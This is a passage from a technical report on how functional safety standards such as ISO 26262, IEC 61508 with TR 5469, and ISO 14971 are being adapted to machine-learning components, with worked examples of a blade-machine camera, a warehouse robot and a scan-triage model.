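| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an uninterpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods can't be used. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, testing is barely affected, because a tester can compare outputs with requirements without looking inside the model. But three quarters of the verification methods can't be used, since many of them require people to read and understand the implementation.

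A neural network that recognises pedestrians has both problems, and the audit gives no score for that case. A method that fails because of one problem will also fail when both are present, so the combined scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. They may well be lower. For instance, a reviewer without a specification can read the model instead, but only if the model is readable.

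The scores are less precise than they look. Salay and Czarnecki made the judgements themselves and did not publish the yes or no behind each *C*. Their list has headings for about 15 verification methods and 26 testing methods. If the methods are weighted equally, one changed judgement would move the verification score by about 0.07 and the testing score by about 0.04, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.26 amounts to three or four judgements. The yes-or-no scale also can't record partial use, though Salay and Czarnecki comment that developers can often apply a method to the parts that a partial specification covers.

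Counting the methods that no longer apply is a poor measure of lost safety. For example, one of the ten design principles forbids using the same variable name twice. It does not apply to a network's parameters, but neither does the mistake it prevents, so losing it does not reduce safety. Branch coverage still applies but can reveal little. It measures how many of the possible outcomes of decisions in the code the tests have exercised. A typical neural network does much the same arithmetic for every image, so a few images can produce excellent coverage without showing how the network handles gloved hands. Radlak and colleagues also point out that the first audit did not examine how well the techniques that still apply deal with the new hazards and faults.

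### Requirements to fill the gaps

The list of requirements missing from Part 6 is stronger evidence against relying on guidance alone than the percentages are. Salay and Czarnecki drafted 12 new requirements and amended three existing ones.

The first new requirement is a decision gate, at which a developer must assess whether conventional programming could acceptably meet the safety requirement and, if so, use it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning because nobody can fully specify a pedestrian. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" may not, since engineers can specify it and meet it by combining radar or lidar with ordinary signal processing. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian, so the stronger obstacle requirement is sometimes enough. It is not enough when a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose which of two obstacles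 to hit.

Under the amended specification requirement, developers who do need machine learning must write the strongest partial specification they can and also specify the data. A partial specification can include invariants, which are rules that certain changes to the input should not change the output. For example, a pedestrian who moves one pixel to the right in the image is still a pedestrian. Developers can use such rules to generate extra training images, check the finished model, or monitor it on the road. The data must cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples of the riskier ones.

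A partial specification is hard to write. A rule could define anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head as a pedestrian, but a computer would then need definitions of a leg and a torso, which are no easier to specify than a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest representations closer to the image, such as a wire-frame body, although a model of this kind still learns partly from examples.

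Most of the other new requirements concern data and training. Developers would have to:

- check the data against its specification and estimate its uncertainty
- choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, or justify a less interpretable one
- show that the features the model uses are causally related to the answer, which rules out recognising pedestrians by the average brightness of the image
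- analyse whether the training procedure handles changes over time and treats dangerous errors as worse than harmless ones
- find out why the model passed or failed a test, because it may have passed for the wrong reason.

A developer could fail an audit against these requirements, but they leave a lot open. The training requirement calls for an analysis of "adequacy" but sets no threshold, and the last item depends on interpretability methods that were immature in 2018. An honest developer who met all 15 would have much better grounds for a safety claim than one who followed the 2011 text, but would still need a separate argument that the remaining error rate was acceptable.

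### Stating the purpose instead of the method

Salay and colleagues' more general recommendation was to state each requirement by its intent rather than in terms of one programming technique. The 2011 text of Part 6 already does this to some extent. Before listing the ten design principles, it names the properties they should achieve, including simplicity, robustness and testability. These properties make sense for a neural network, even though the advice about pointers doesn't.

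Structural coverage can be treated the same way. Developers measure it to judge whether their tests are complete and to show that the software has no unintended functions. For a neural network, Salay and Czarnecki suggest alternatives such as neuron coverage, roughly the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Someone would still have to show that tests with high neuron coverage find dangerous faults. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, treats IEC 61508 similarly, judging methods for testing neural networks by the safety properties that the standard's software part is meant to secure.

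This recommendation favours amending the standard over replacing it. If developers still need to prevent faults, find and repair them, and contain the ones that remain, the stages built around those purposes can stay. All 12 new requirements fit into existing phases of Part 6, one at the start of software development and 11 in unit design and testing. However, Salay and Czarnecki assumed that machine learning would be confined to individual components. The audits therefore support amendment for systems that developers have divided into components, but provide much less evidence about end-to-end learning, where the case for a new process is strongest.

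ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) did not force developers to use the methods it listed, which complicates the argument against guidance alone. Developers could use other methods if they gave a rationale that these fulfilled the requirement. They could also depart from a requirement itself if they had a rationale and someone assessed it. So a developer could drop branch coverage, measure something more useful and still comply, and guidance could explain how. This weakens any claim that compliance was impossible because 40% of the techniques were inapplicable.

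But the same clauses also let a developer do less. Where a table offers alternative methods, a rationale based on the listed ones is sufficient, according to a note. A developer could therefore report branch coverage for a neural network and satisfy that clause, whatever the guidance advised. Substituting methods also doesn't help with training data, because Part 6 had no specific requirement for it that a substitute could fulfil.

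Radlak and colleagues, most of them at the safety consultancy exida, make the best case for keeping the existing structure. They assign machine learning tasks to the documents, or "work products", that ISO 26262 already requires, and use a lane detection system as their example. Under its software requirements document, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%, a figure they admit is arbitrary. In the report on dependent failures, they then record that the second set of labels was not independent, because someone had produced it by shifting the first set by a constant amount. The 2011 standard already required such a report, although it never mentioned labels.

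They argue that a separate standard would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict existing ones. They disagree with the Waterloo approach on one practical point, saying that machine learning work should start when developers define the vehicle function, well before Part 6 applies. For example, two different neural networks that check each other may need two graphics processors, and it may be too late to add the second once software development begins.

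Their proposal supports the case against a new process better than the case for guidance alone. They accept that ISO 26262's requirements do not cover the specific properties of machine learning, and they leave performance and pass-or-fail criteria out of scope. They had not validated the approach and called it a preliminary proposal for use until a dedicated standard existed.

### Later editions

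Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, found three adaptations critically necessary, which Radlak and colleagues summarise as concerning training, model sensitivity and test design. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) identifies inspections and structural coverage as practices that need special treatment for neural networks. Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, instead matched published machine learning techniques to the phases of the V-model. This agreement is some evidence, but several of the researchers knew and cited one another's work, and none independently re-scored the list.

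No one seems to have published a method-by-method audit of the second edition. Its wording moved somewhat in the direction Salay and colleagues wanted. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lists "more detailed objectives" among its main changes and explicitly allows developers to replace a recommended method with an unlisted one if they justify it. An audit of this edition might therefore find fewer strict obstacles. The edition still does not explicitly address neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026).

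More freedom for developers also means more work for assessors, who have to judge each rationale on its merits. In its slides *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), the engineering company HORIBA MIRA complains of "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262, even with conventional systems and even though the standard sets out what to do and not necessarily how. Stating a requirement by its intent helps little if the assessor only checks that a document exists.

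The third edition is now in preparation. ISO confirmed the 2018 text of Part 6 in 2024 and lists it as due for revision. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the certification company UL Solutions, describes the early plans. Under those plans, the new edition will tailor how Part 6 applies to machine learning, extend Annex C to the configuration of learned models, add guidelines for handling training data, and align with ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on AI in road vehicles.

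UL Solutions expected publication in 2027, but the date has since slipped. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training company Omnex, lists the second draft for the last quarter of 2026, the draft for international vote for a year later, and publication for the second quarter of 2028. Part 6 of the first draft drew about 300 comments, more than any other part. Omnex still lists machine learning validation, including training data and drift, as a gap for the committee to close.

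The plans combine supplementary requirements with guidance. Annex C is normative in the 2018 edition, so new rules there could bind anyone who claims compliance. "Guidelines" for training data may turn out to be only informative. A developer could then comply with Part 6 without specifying the training data. Salay and Czarnecki wanted such a specification to be the first addition to Part 6's requirements for software specifications.

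## IEC 61508: what the standards committees decided about AI in safety functions

The ISO 26262 committee is adapting a list of methods for one industry, but IEC 61508 has to work for warehouse robots, chemical plants and any other equipment with an electronic safety function. Its committees first sorted AI technology by how far the existing standard can cover it, then began writing requirements for the technology it can't cover.

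ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, starts from the premise that established functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards has reprinted it in full.

Drafting was running late by the time of *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, in which Ladkin (2022) recalled that people working on the text had thought it almost ready a year earlier. He was not convinced that many of them understood machine learning. In slides for an industry event, Lundteigen (2024) names the chip maker NVIDIA as convenor of the TR 5469 group, and Siemens and NVIDIA as convenors for IEC 61508. A company that sells AI hardware benefits if standards admit AI to safety functions,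 so the committee's statements that existing standards fall short probably deserve more weight than its statements that developers can close the gap.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 grades each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The examples here apply the levels to the blade machine:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
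|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A model applies the brake when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model warns technicians that the brake is wearing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool writes part of the interlock program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
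| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A model slows the machine when someone approaches, so the interlock acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A model plans production on a separate computer |

The technology class is the grading introduced earlier. Existing standards are enough for class I. For class II, additional requirements and methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. Nobody yet knows of adequate methods for class III.

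A learned component can belong to class I. Suppose the blade's manufacturer predicts stopping time from blade speed by fitting a straight line to test data. Training produces only two numbers, and an engineer can check both against the physics of the brake. According to TR 5469, developers can take such a model through the existing life cycle if they analyse and verify its parameters after training. The size of the model matters more than its type. Decision trees, for example, soon become too complex for anyone to follow in real applications, despite their reputation for being readable.

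Developers can use existing standards for class I technology at every usage level, and for any class at level D. For class II technology at levels A1 to C, they need an "appropriate set of requirements". They build this set from the risk reduction concepts of existing standards and the methods that TR 5469 surveys. For class III technology at these levels, the committee knew of no suitable set in 2024. Except at level D, training has to end before the product enters service.

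The entry for class II is the same at every level from A1 to C, so the table doesn't help a manufacturer decide how much less evidence is enough for a model that only reduces how often the interlock acts. SILs don't appear in the table either.

Whether a model belongs in class II or class III depends on which methods are known as well as on the model itself. If someone publishes an adequate method, an unchanged class III model becomes class II. An assessor and a developer can also disagree about whether the available methods achieve "the necessary risk reduction". Settling that question requires most of the safety argument, so the class is closer to a conclusion about the evidence than to a label assigned at the start.

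### Deriving acceptance criteria

For technology that existing standards can't fully cover, TR 5469 offers what it calls a three-stage realization principle. The stages follow information through an AI system. The developer acquires data, induces knowledge from the data and from human expertise (which includes training), and then has the system process new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage the developer:

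1. chooses the properties that matter, such as robustness to small changes in the input
2. breaks each property down into topics
3. finds methods that deal with each topic
4. sets acceptance criteria for the results, which may include numerical limits
5. combines the criteria in an overall argument that the risk is acceptable under a general rule, such as reducing it as low as reasonably practicable.

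At the knowledge induction stage, a desirable property is "specifiability", meaning that developers can state what the model should do. This property covers the policy for labelling images. In an example policy for a car's camera, people mark the lane boundaries pixel by pixel. The policy uses the same labelling scheme as Radlak and colleagues, including the 10% check that they called arbitrary.

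The advice on test data is more specific. The developer has to ask four questions, which for the blade camera would be roughly these:

- Does every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, such as a gloved hand near the blade, have matching data?
- Do the test data cover the reasonable variations of that scenario, such as different gloves and lighting?
- Are there enough images of each variation, and are they diverse enough?
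- Does the model's answer stay the same under changes that a person would ignore?

An annex suggests measures of three strengths, for low, middle and high requirements, but the committee doesn't tie them to SILs. For the middle strength, the data should in principle include every pair of relevant conditions, and for the high strength developers may have to cover every combination of three. With ten conditions of five values each, as in the earlier example, there are 1,125 pairs of values and 15,000 triples. A single image shows 45 pairs and 120 triples, so covering all the pairs takes at least 25 images and covering all the triples takes at least 125. A well-chosen set need not be much larger, and it would be far smaller than the 3,000 images, all processed without error, calculated earlier for a modest claim about missed hands. Such coverage reveals forgotten conditions but provides little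 evidence of a low failure rate.

Some of the difficulty remains even with good data. In conventional software, engineers usually design the measures against different hazards so that they don't interfere with each other, and test each one separately. With a learned component, adding training images of gloved hands may also change how the model responds to bare hands.

The committee also judged it reasonable for developers to start from the traditional functional safety life cycle and adapt it, for example by allowing repeated rounds of training within the V-model. Another annex matches the phases of IEC 61508 with the processes in ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The software design and development phase corresponds to three AI processes: knowledge acquisition, data engineering and implementation. On this view, machine learning adds work to an existing phase, which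 favours supplementary requirements over a new process. But the annex does not test whether these activities would produce enough evidence.

### The old techniques, row by row

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists techniques much as Part 6 of ISO 26262 does. Annex A of TR 5469 goes through them in 19 tables and comments on how each applies to AI. Formally the annex covers only class I elements, although many comments concern trained models. Most of its roughly 150 rows state little more than that the technique is applicable. Close to a third restrict or qualify the answer, usually by separating software that is the same in every application from the trained model:

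| Technique | General software, such as libraries | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult to apply |
| Tracing system safety requirements to software requirements | As for conventional software | Sometimes hard, because "detect all pedestrians" is hard to define |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole application |
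| Structural test coverage | Applicable | Applicable to the code that describes the model, but less informative |
| Limits on module size | Applicable | Developers should count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |

The row on tracing requirements includes a partial answer to the specification problem. Two documents on safety sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, define a person detection function and break it down into smaller ones. For example, a requirement might be that a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance. An assessor can check this whether the software was trained or written by hand, so part of the specification already exists for some perception tasks.

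In other rows, the guidance works as intended, making an existing technique more useful without adding an obligation. For instance, IEC 61508-3 already requires developers to analyse the impact of a change. The annex adds that, before an AI model enters service, they can define a protocol for changing it, because they know it will be retrained. It also suggests using graceful degradation when the model's certainty falls.

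A rating of "applicable" can also mean very little. The annex correctly rates probabilistic testing as applicable, but this doesn't shorten the test times calculated earlier. Some ratings are also debatable. The annex calls stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier inputs, inappropriate for AI, but an image classifier that judges each picture separately is stateless. The committee gives no evidence for most of its ratings, so they are best read as expert opinion.

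IEC 61508-3 (2010) names AI in one row, listing "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the architectural techniques for dealing with faults, next to graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration. The entry concerns a system that uses AI to correct faults, which is different from using a learned component to recognise a hand, so it is weak evidence that the 2010 edition had already ruled on learned safety functions. The annex notes only that the entry is under review for a future edition. A Technical Report could not have changed the recommendation in any case.

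### The camera over the blade, element by element

TR 5469 includes an example similar to the blade camera. A neural network turns pictures from a warehouse robot's cameras into a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. Conventional software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. TR 5469 treats only the network and its output as learned, and the committee expects developers to validate the other components under existing standards.

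The blade machine could use the same design, with a light curtain as a backup. A light curtain is a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts them. Under the draft third edition of IEC 61508, the documents would divide up like this:

| Element | Classification | What would govern it |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries and the code that runs the model | Class I | IEC 61508-3 |
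| Camera electronics and computer | Hardware, so no class | IEC 61508-2 |
| Trained model | Level A1, class II at best | IEC 61508 together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, with IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1 as sources of performance requirements |
| Program that checks the distance and applies the brake | Conventional software | IEC 61508-3 |
| Light curtain and its brake circuit | No AI | Existing standards for safety sensors and machine controls |

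Annex A notes that developers typically train models with off-the-shelf packages such as TensorFlow, which makes it difficult to insist on certified training tools. They can then convert the finished model with a certified program before it runs on the machine. Certifying the converter gives grounds for trusting the conversion, but not what the model has learned.

The committee places the robot's network in class II, but its example doesn't establish that the network belongs there. The committee lists six properties to consider, including robustness and verifiability, and works through verifiability at the processing stage. The criteria it gives, such as "test plans" and "predetermined stopping criteria", have no numerical limits. It says the same analysis applies to the other properties. A manufacturer of the blade machine would have to set all the missing limits and show that meeting them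 achieves SIL 2. If it could not, the model would belong in class III and no document in the table would cover it.

### The third edition and TS 22440

Work on binding text followed. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the original proposal for ISO/IEC TS 22440, states that existing horizontal functional safety standards "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems", and that this makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. The statement is not neutral, because anyone proposing a new standard has to argue that the old ones fall short. Still, the proposal cites TR 5469 as having investigated the problem widely, and it calls for requirements as well as guidance.

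On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC closed the single TS 22440 project and registered a first part titled "Requirements". Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 contains examples. The German standards body DIN says Part 1 is intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so it supplements the existing process. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

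In the draft of Part 1 posted by BSI, the scope of the third edition of IEC 61508 covers class I software outright, and class II software in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The draft calls these "software technology classes" and mentions class III only in a note about hardware. The note allows engineers to apply SILs to a computer that runs algorithms of any class, which is sensible because a chip's failure rate does not depend on whether the program it runs is learned.

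The draft scope of Part 3, also posted by BSI, is ambiguous. It begins "Does apply to" class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. Part 3 may cover all three classes, or the words "does not apply to" may be missing before classes II and III. If it covers all three, it would include class III technology, for which TR 5469 offers no adequate methods, and only a note would point developers of class II software to TS 22440.

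The clause numbering was also unsettled. The draft of Part 1 refers to clause 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the definition of class III, but in IEC's draft of Part 4 that clause defines "direct verification", a term for checking the output of a software tool.

Voting on the final drafts of Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's summary of changes for Part 1 still lists a clarification of the scope on AI. The summary for Part 3 doesn't mention the classes. Neither quotes the scope clause, so they don't show how Part 3 treats classes II and III. The answer matters for some time, because IEC's 2025 draft proposed keeping the contents unchanged until 2028.

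Several other changes in Part 3 could affect machine learning. IEC has added requirements for offline support tools and for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Training software may count as an offline support tool, since it produces part of the final product. The summary also mentions separate guidance on "data driven systems". This may not refer to learned components, because the informative annex on data in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 dealt with systems that engineers configure with application data.

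TS 22440 seems to be further from completion. Its third part was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC publishes the third edition before ISO/IEC finishes the requirements in Part 1 of TS 22440, the new edition will cover a developer's class II software only in combination with that unfinished document.

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, describe much the same gap in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They think current laws and standards do not give clear guidelines for safety-critical railway AI. They report that railways currently use AI only for tasks that are not safety-critical, and they treat TR 5469 as interim guidance until TS 22440 arrives.

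Unclear rules are only part of the reason. The same engineers note that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy. If a model with 99% accuracy made one safety decision an hour, it would make an error about every 100 hours, 1,000 times as often as the least demanding SIL allows for dangerous failures. Some errors would be harmless and other equipment might catch the rest, but better guidance would not make up for a difference this large.

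In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) describes the difficulty as one of responsibility. He is head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and also works on the rules. He expects that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He can also imagine having to explain one day why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident.

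Kindermann also describes the direction of the drafting in October 2025. Some people argue that committees should not regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 too strictly. He has seen people feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves well, so he would still ask AI developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works. These are ordinary functional safety practices, and most could fit into existing stages.

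A binding requirement helps only if developers have a method that can meet it. An abstract for a talk at an event held by the consultancy exida describes the path to AI in safety systems as longer than people first expected. It raises the question of whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether engineers have yet to discover crucial ones. If crucial methods are still undiscovered, TS 22440 can make clear what evidence is missing, but many models will stay in class III.

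### Keeping the learned part behind a monitor

Manufacturers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the learned component out of the safety function. TR 5469 describes two main ways to do this with conventional technology. A monitor can detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a backup, which may just cut the power. Alternatively, a supervisor can limit the AI's actions to a range that engineers know is safe. The committee prefers using an architecture that tolerates failures to only improving the quality of the AI.

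Added guidance can cover much of this case. IEC 61508-3 already lists independent monitors among its architectural techniques, and the monitor is conventional software with a complete specification. A developer can meet the existing clauses and have about as much reason to trust the monitor as to trust any other safety program.

The manufacturer must identify exactly which device provides the risk reduction. Suppose hands approach the blade 1,000 times a year and the light curtain fails to stop it once in a million approaches. The curtain alone then fails dangerously once in 1,000 years on average, which is within the SIL 2 band. A camera that slows the blade beforehand adds protection, but the manufacturer needs no integrity claim for it.

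With a cheaper curtain that fails once in 10,000 approaches, the average interval is only ten years. Adding a camera that stops the blade in 99% of cases raises it to 1,000 years, if the camera and the curtain fail independently. If the factory then buys new gloves and the camera starts to miss one hand in ten, the interval drops to 100 years, just short of SIL 2. Because this design depends on the camera to reach its target, the camera belongs at level A1, even if the manufacturer describes it as an additional feature.

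Read literally, the classification table would rule out an opaque model in some of these designs, even behind an excellent monitor. AI that changes how often a safety system has to act is at level C, and the committee knew of no suitable requirements for class III technology at that level. Yet according to a note in TR 5469, level C includes AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. A manufacturer can probably resolve the conflict by designing the monitor for the highest possible number of demands, so that the model cannot overload it.

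A monitor also has to act early enough. Take a warehouse robot that travels at speed *v*, brakes with deceleration *a* and needs a time *t* to react. It stops within

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a reaction time of a quarter of a second, the stopping distance *d* is 1.5 metres, so a monitor that waits until the robot is 1 metre from a wall will intervene too late. Control engineers use "barrier functions" to extend this reasoning to more complicated machines. They calculate a region that the machine cannot leave under stated worst-case assumptions, and they make the monitor take over before the machine reaches the edge.

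These assumptions reduce the benefit of the AI. If engineers allow for a wet floor and halve the assumed deceleration, *d* rises to 2.5 metres, and the robot may keep stopping in aisles it could have driven through safely. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which leaves little reason to use it.

Perception is the hardest case for this approach. The braking calculation needs the distance to the nearest person, and if a learned component supplies that distance, its errors pass straight into the monitor. To catch a model that overlooks a person, the monitor needs another way to detect that person, and if a conventional sensor could do so reliably, the manufacturer would hardly need the model. TR 5469 acknowledges that a technical supervisor is not feasible in some situations, such as highly complex decisions.

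Engineers can sometimes replace a recognition task with an easier one, as in Salay and Czarnecki's example of obstacles and pedestrians. A light curtain reacts to anything in its path, so it does not have to recognise a hand. This works if nothing else needs to pass through the beams. On a saw, where operators push wood towards the blade, the curtain would stop the machine for every plank. The saw therefore still needs a learned component to tell wood from fingers.

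A monitor can also check the model's inputs and confidence instead of its answer. A conventional program can reject an image that is completely black, but simple limits are unlikely to expose gaps in the training data when each image has thousands of pixels. The model's confidence is also unreliable, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes an experimental monitor built from formal specifications, but it can check only what someone has been able to specify.

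TR 5469 permits the monitor to be a learned component too, if the developer justifies how independent the two models are, for instance by showing that different teams trained them on different data. But if the machine relies on the second model for safety, that model needs its own class and safety argument.

Human supervision has limits as well. In one of the committee's examples, an automated car slows for black ice that the driver has not noticed. The driver can't see why the car has slowed and takes over.

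The warehouse robot's design reduces the problem because its network estimates distances and does not have to recognize people. Conventional software can therefore handle the rest, and engineers can compare the estimates with measured distances. But the robot still relies on the network to detect objects. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a similar case on the railway, where failing to detect an obstacle on the track can kill people. They report that railways do not currently use AI for such tasks.

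## ISO 14971: guidance that leaves medical risk management unchanged

The committee responsible for ISO 14971 has relied on guidance alone more clearly than any other. While the IEC 61508 committees were drafting binding requirements for AI, it decided that medical device manufacturers needed only an explanation of the existing risk management process. ISO (2026) published that explanation in June as ISO/TS 24971-2, which covers risks specific to AI and machine learning and how to manage them under ISO 14971.

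The breadth of ISO 14971 made this choice easier. The standard requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards in both normal and fault conditions. It therefore covers a model that misses a tumour while working as its developers built it, whereas ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctions. The later steps of ISO 14971 apply equally to hand-written and trained software.

### From a white paper to two ballots

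The guidance began with a 2020 white paper by BSI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. According to BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), one of the white paper's main findings was that manufacturers needed help applying ISO 14971 to AI. AAMI issued a consensus report in 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, added the report to its list of recognised standards in January 2023. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2023) describes it as the first AI-focused document on that list.

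AAMI (2023) then republished substantially the same text as a technical information report, AAMI TIR 34971:2023, and BSI published it as a British Standard. Pat Baird, co-chair of AAMI's AI committee, said that the risk management process was the same but that there were "new ways to fail". BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) explains that AAMI and BSI had always intended the text to become international guidance. ISO (2024) registered a committee draft that January. ISO (2025) held a vote on a final draft from 28 August to 20 November, and ISO (2026) held a second vote on a revised draft from 26 February to 21 May.

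The 2023 guide already included a statement that it adds no process or requirements to ISO 14971, and both final drafts kept it. The drafters seem to have started from this position instead of testing the process on real devices, so their decision is only weak evidence that the process is adequate. They also had an interest in the outcome. Two members of the ISO working group, Baird and the convener Jos van Vroonhoven, describe the drafting in *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024). Both work for Philips, and a device manufacturer benefits if it can keep its existing procedures.

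The second draft was stricter than the first in several places:

| Subject | 2025 draft | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | No exclusion in the scope | Does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI |
| Risk management team | "Can require" six kinds of expertise | "Should include" seven kinds |
| Monitoring, if the manufacturer considers it necessary for safety | The plan "should" include the methods and the data to collect | The plan "shall" include them |
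| Testing the model | "Can be used" to verify risk controls | "Is required" to verify that the device meets its acceptance criteria |
| Failures that give the user no warning | Not in the clause on overall remaining risk | Manufacturers should include them in the overall remaining risk |
| Returning to an earlier version | Verify that the old version works as specified | Also check that the change does not add or increase risks |

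ISO's 2025 draft uses the word "shall", which is odd in a document that adds no requirements. Its new wording on monitoring probably changes little, because ISO 14971 already requires a plan for collecting and reviewing information after the sale. The draft also states that the new training data and new test data for a retrained model "shall" be separate sets. This is harder to explain as a restatement, because ISO 14971, which covers syringes as well as software, has no rule about data sets. Still, a competent manufacturer could hardly verify a retrained model without separating the two, so the rule adds little to what honest compliance with ISO 14971 already involves.

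### What the guidance adds to each step

ISO 14971 requires the people who manage risk to be competent in the technologies involved. For machine learning, ISO's 2026 draft lists competence in model development, IT, algorithm testing, software validation, usability, clinical workflow and data management. The clinical expert, for example, must be able to judge whether a model's results are relevant in practice, which a data scientist may not be able to do.

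The draft also advises manufacturers to set the model's acceptance criteria during concept development, before any testing. Otherwise a manufacturer that hoped for 95% and measured 91% might lower its target to 90%. These criteria differ from the criteria for acceptable risk, because a model can reach its performance target and still be too dangerous for its intended use.

The guidance helps most with hazard identification. According to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, the published version has a table of 15 examples that link hazards to possible harm and risk controls. The examples cover subjects including data quality, overfitting, data storage and overtrust, and NSF considers the table the most useful part of the document. Such a list can alert a manufacturer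 to problems it has never met. BSI's guide describes a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A medical model might similarly learn to recognise the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients.

Schmitt reports that Baird has wondered whether an incomplete list is better than none. Under ISO 14971, an incomplete list is probably better, because manufacturers must look for foreseeable hazards whether or not the guidance lists them. The guidance also has a catalogue of questions about safety-related characteristics, which NSF points out is explicitly not a checklist.

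The guidance has an annex on bias, which it defines as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups. Van Vroonhoven gives the example of a model trained only on men, which may be wrong about women. To look for such effects, the 2026 draft suggests changing the age or gender in a patient record and comparing the model's diagnoses before and after. The draft acknowledges that some conditions do depend on age or sex. The method also suits written records better than scans, because editing the record does not change the signs of age in the image. For scans, the manufacturer needs enough real patients from each group. If performance differs between groups, the manufacturer can restrict the device's intended use.

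Risk estimation is harder because manufacturers cannot always estimate how probable harm is. When they can't, under the drafts, they use severity alone. This stops a manufacturer from assuming that errors it has not measured are rare. But judged by severity alone, a model that misses 5% of ill patients poses the same risk as one that misses 12%, so the rule does not replace measurement.

The guidance keeps ISO 14971's order of priority for controlling risks. Manufacturers should first make the design safer, for instance by checking the training data or accepting only realistic values in data entry fields. Next come protective measures such as alarms and human oversight, then warnings and training for users.

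Human oversight becomes less effective as a device becomes more autonomous. NSF describes six levels of autonomy, from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5. The 2025 draft warns that high autonomy can leave users less aware of the situation and less able to step in, but also recognises that autonomy can improve patient care.

After the sale, a manufacturer can retrain a model by recalculating its parameters with new training data, and can test the result before hospitals receive it. It can also change the type of model, the learning algorithm or the acceptance criteria, which means repeating most of the development. A continuously learning device instead adjusts its parameters on actual patient data while in use. The original test results describe the model before these adjustments, so they become less informative as it learns. The medical guidance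 nevertheless permits continuous learning and treats it as one more factor to watch, whereas TR 5469 rules it out in almost every role.

The 2025 draft has no advice specific to machine learning on management's responsibilities, the risk management file, risk evaluation, the evaluation of risks that remain after controls, or the final review before sale. For these steps, it refers manufacturers to the general guidance. These are largely the steps where a manufacturer defines acceptable risk and decides whether the device meets that definition.

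### A model that sorts scans

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. The model checks scans from 10,000 patients a year, of whom 200 (2%) have the illness it looks for. It flags 95% of the ill patients, a share known as its sensitivity, and misses the other 10, whose scans wait in the ordinary queue. The hospital then replaces its scanner, and the sensitivity drifts down to 88%, so the model misses 24 ill patients a year. The 14 extra misses are only 0.14% of all patients, so a manufacturer that tracked overall accuracy might not notice them.

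ISO 14971 has a step for each part of this problem, but the manufacturer has to supply the numbers:

| Step in ISO 14971 | Applied to the scan model | What the manufacturer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | A missed illness delays treatment, and a new scanner could cause more misses | Which scanners and patient groups to consider |
| Estimate the risk | 10 misses a year, and the share of delays that cause harm | How many ill patients to test |
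| Evaluate the risk | Compare the estimate with the criteria for acceptable risk | How much harm from delays is acceptable |
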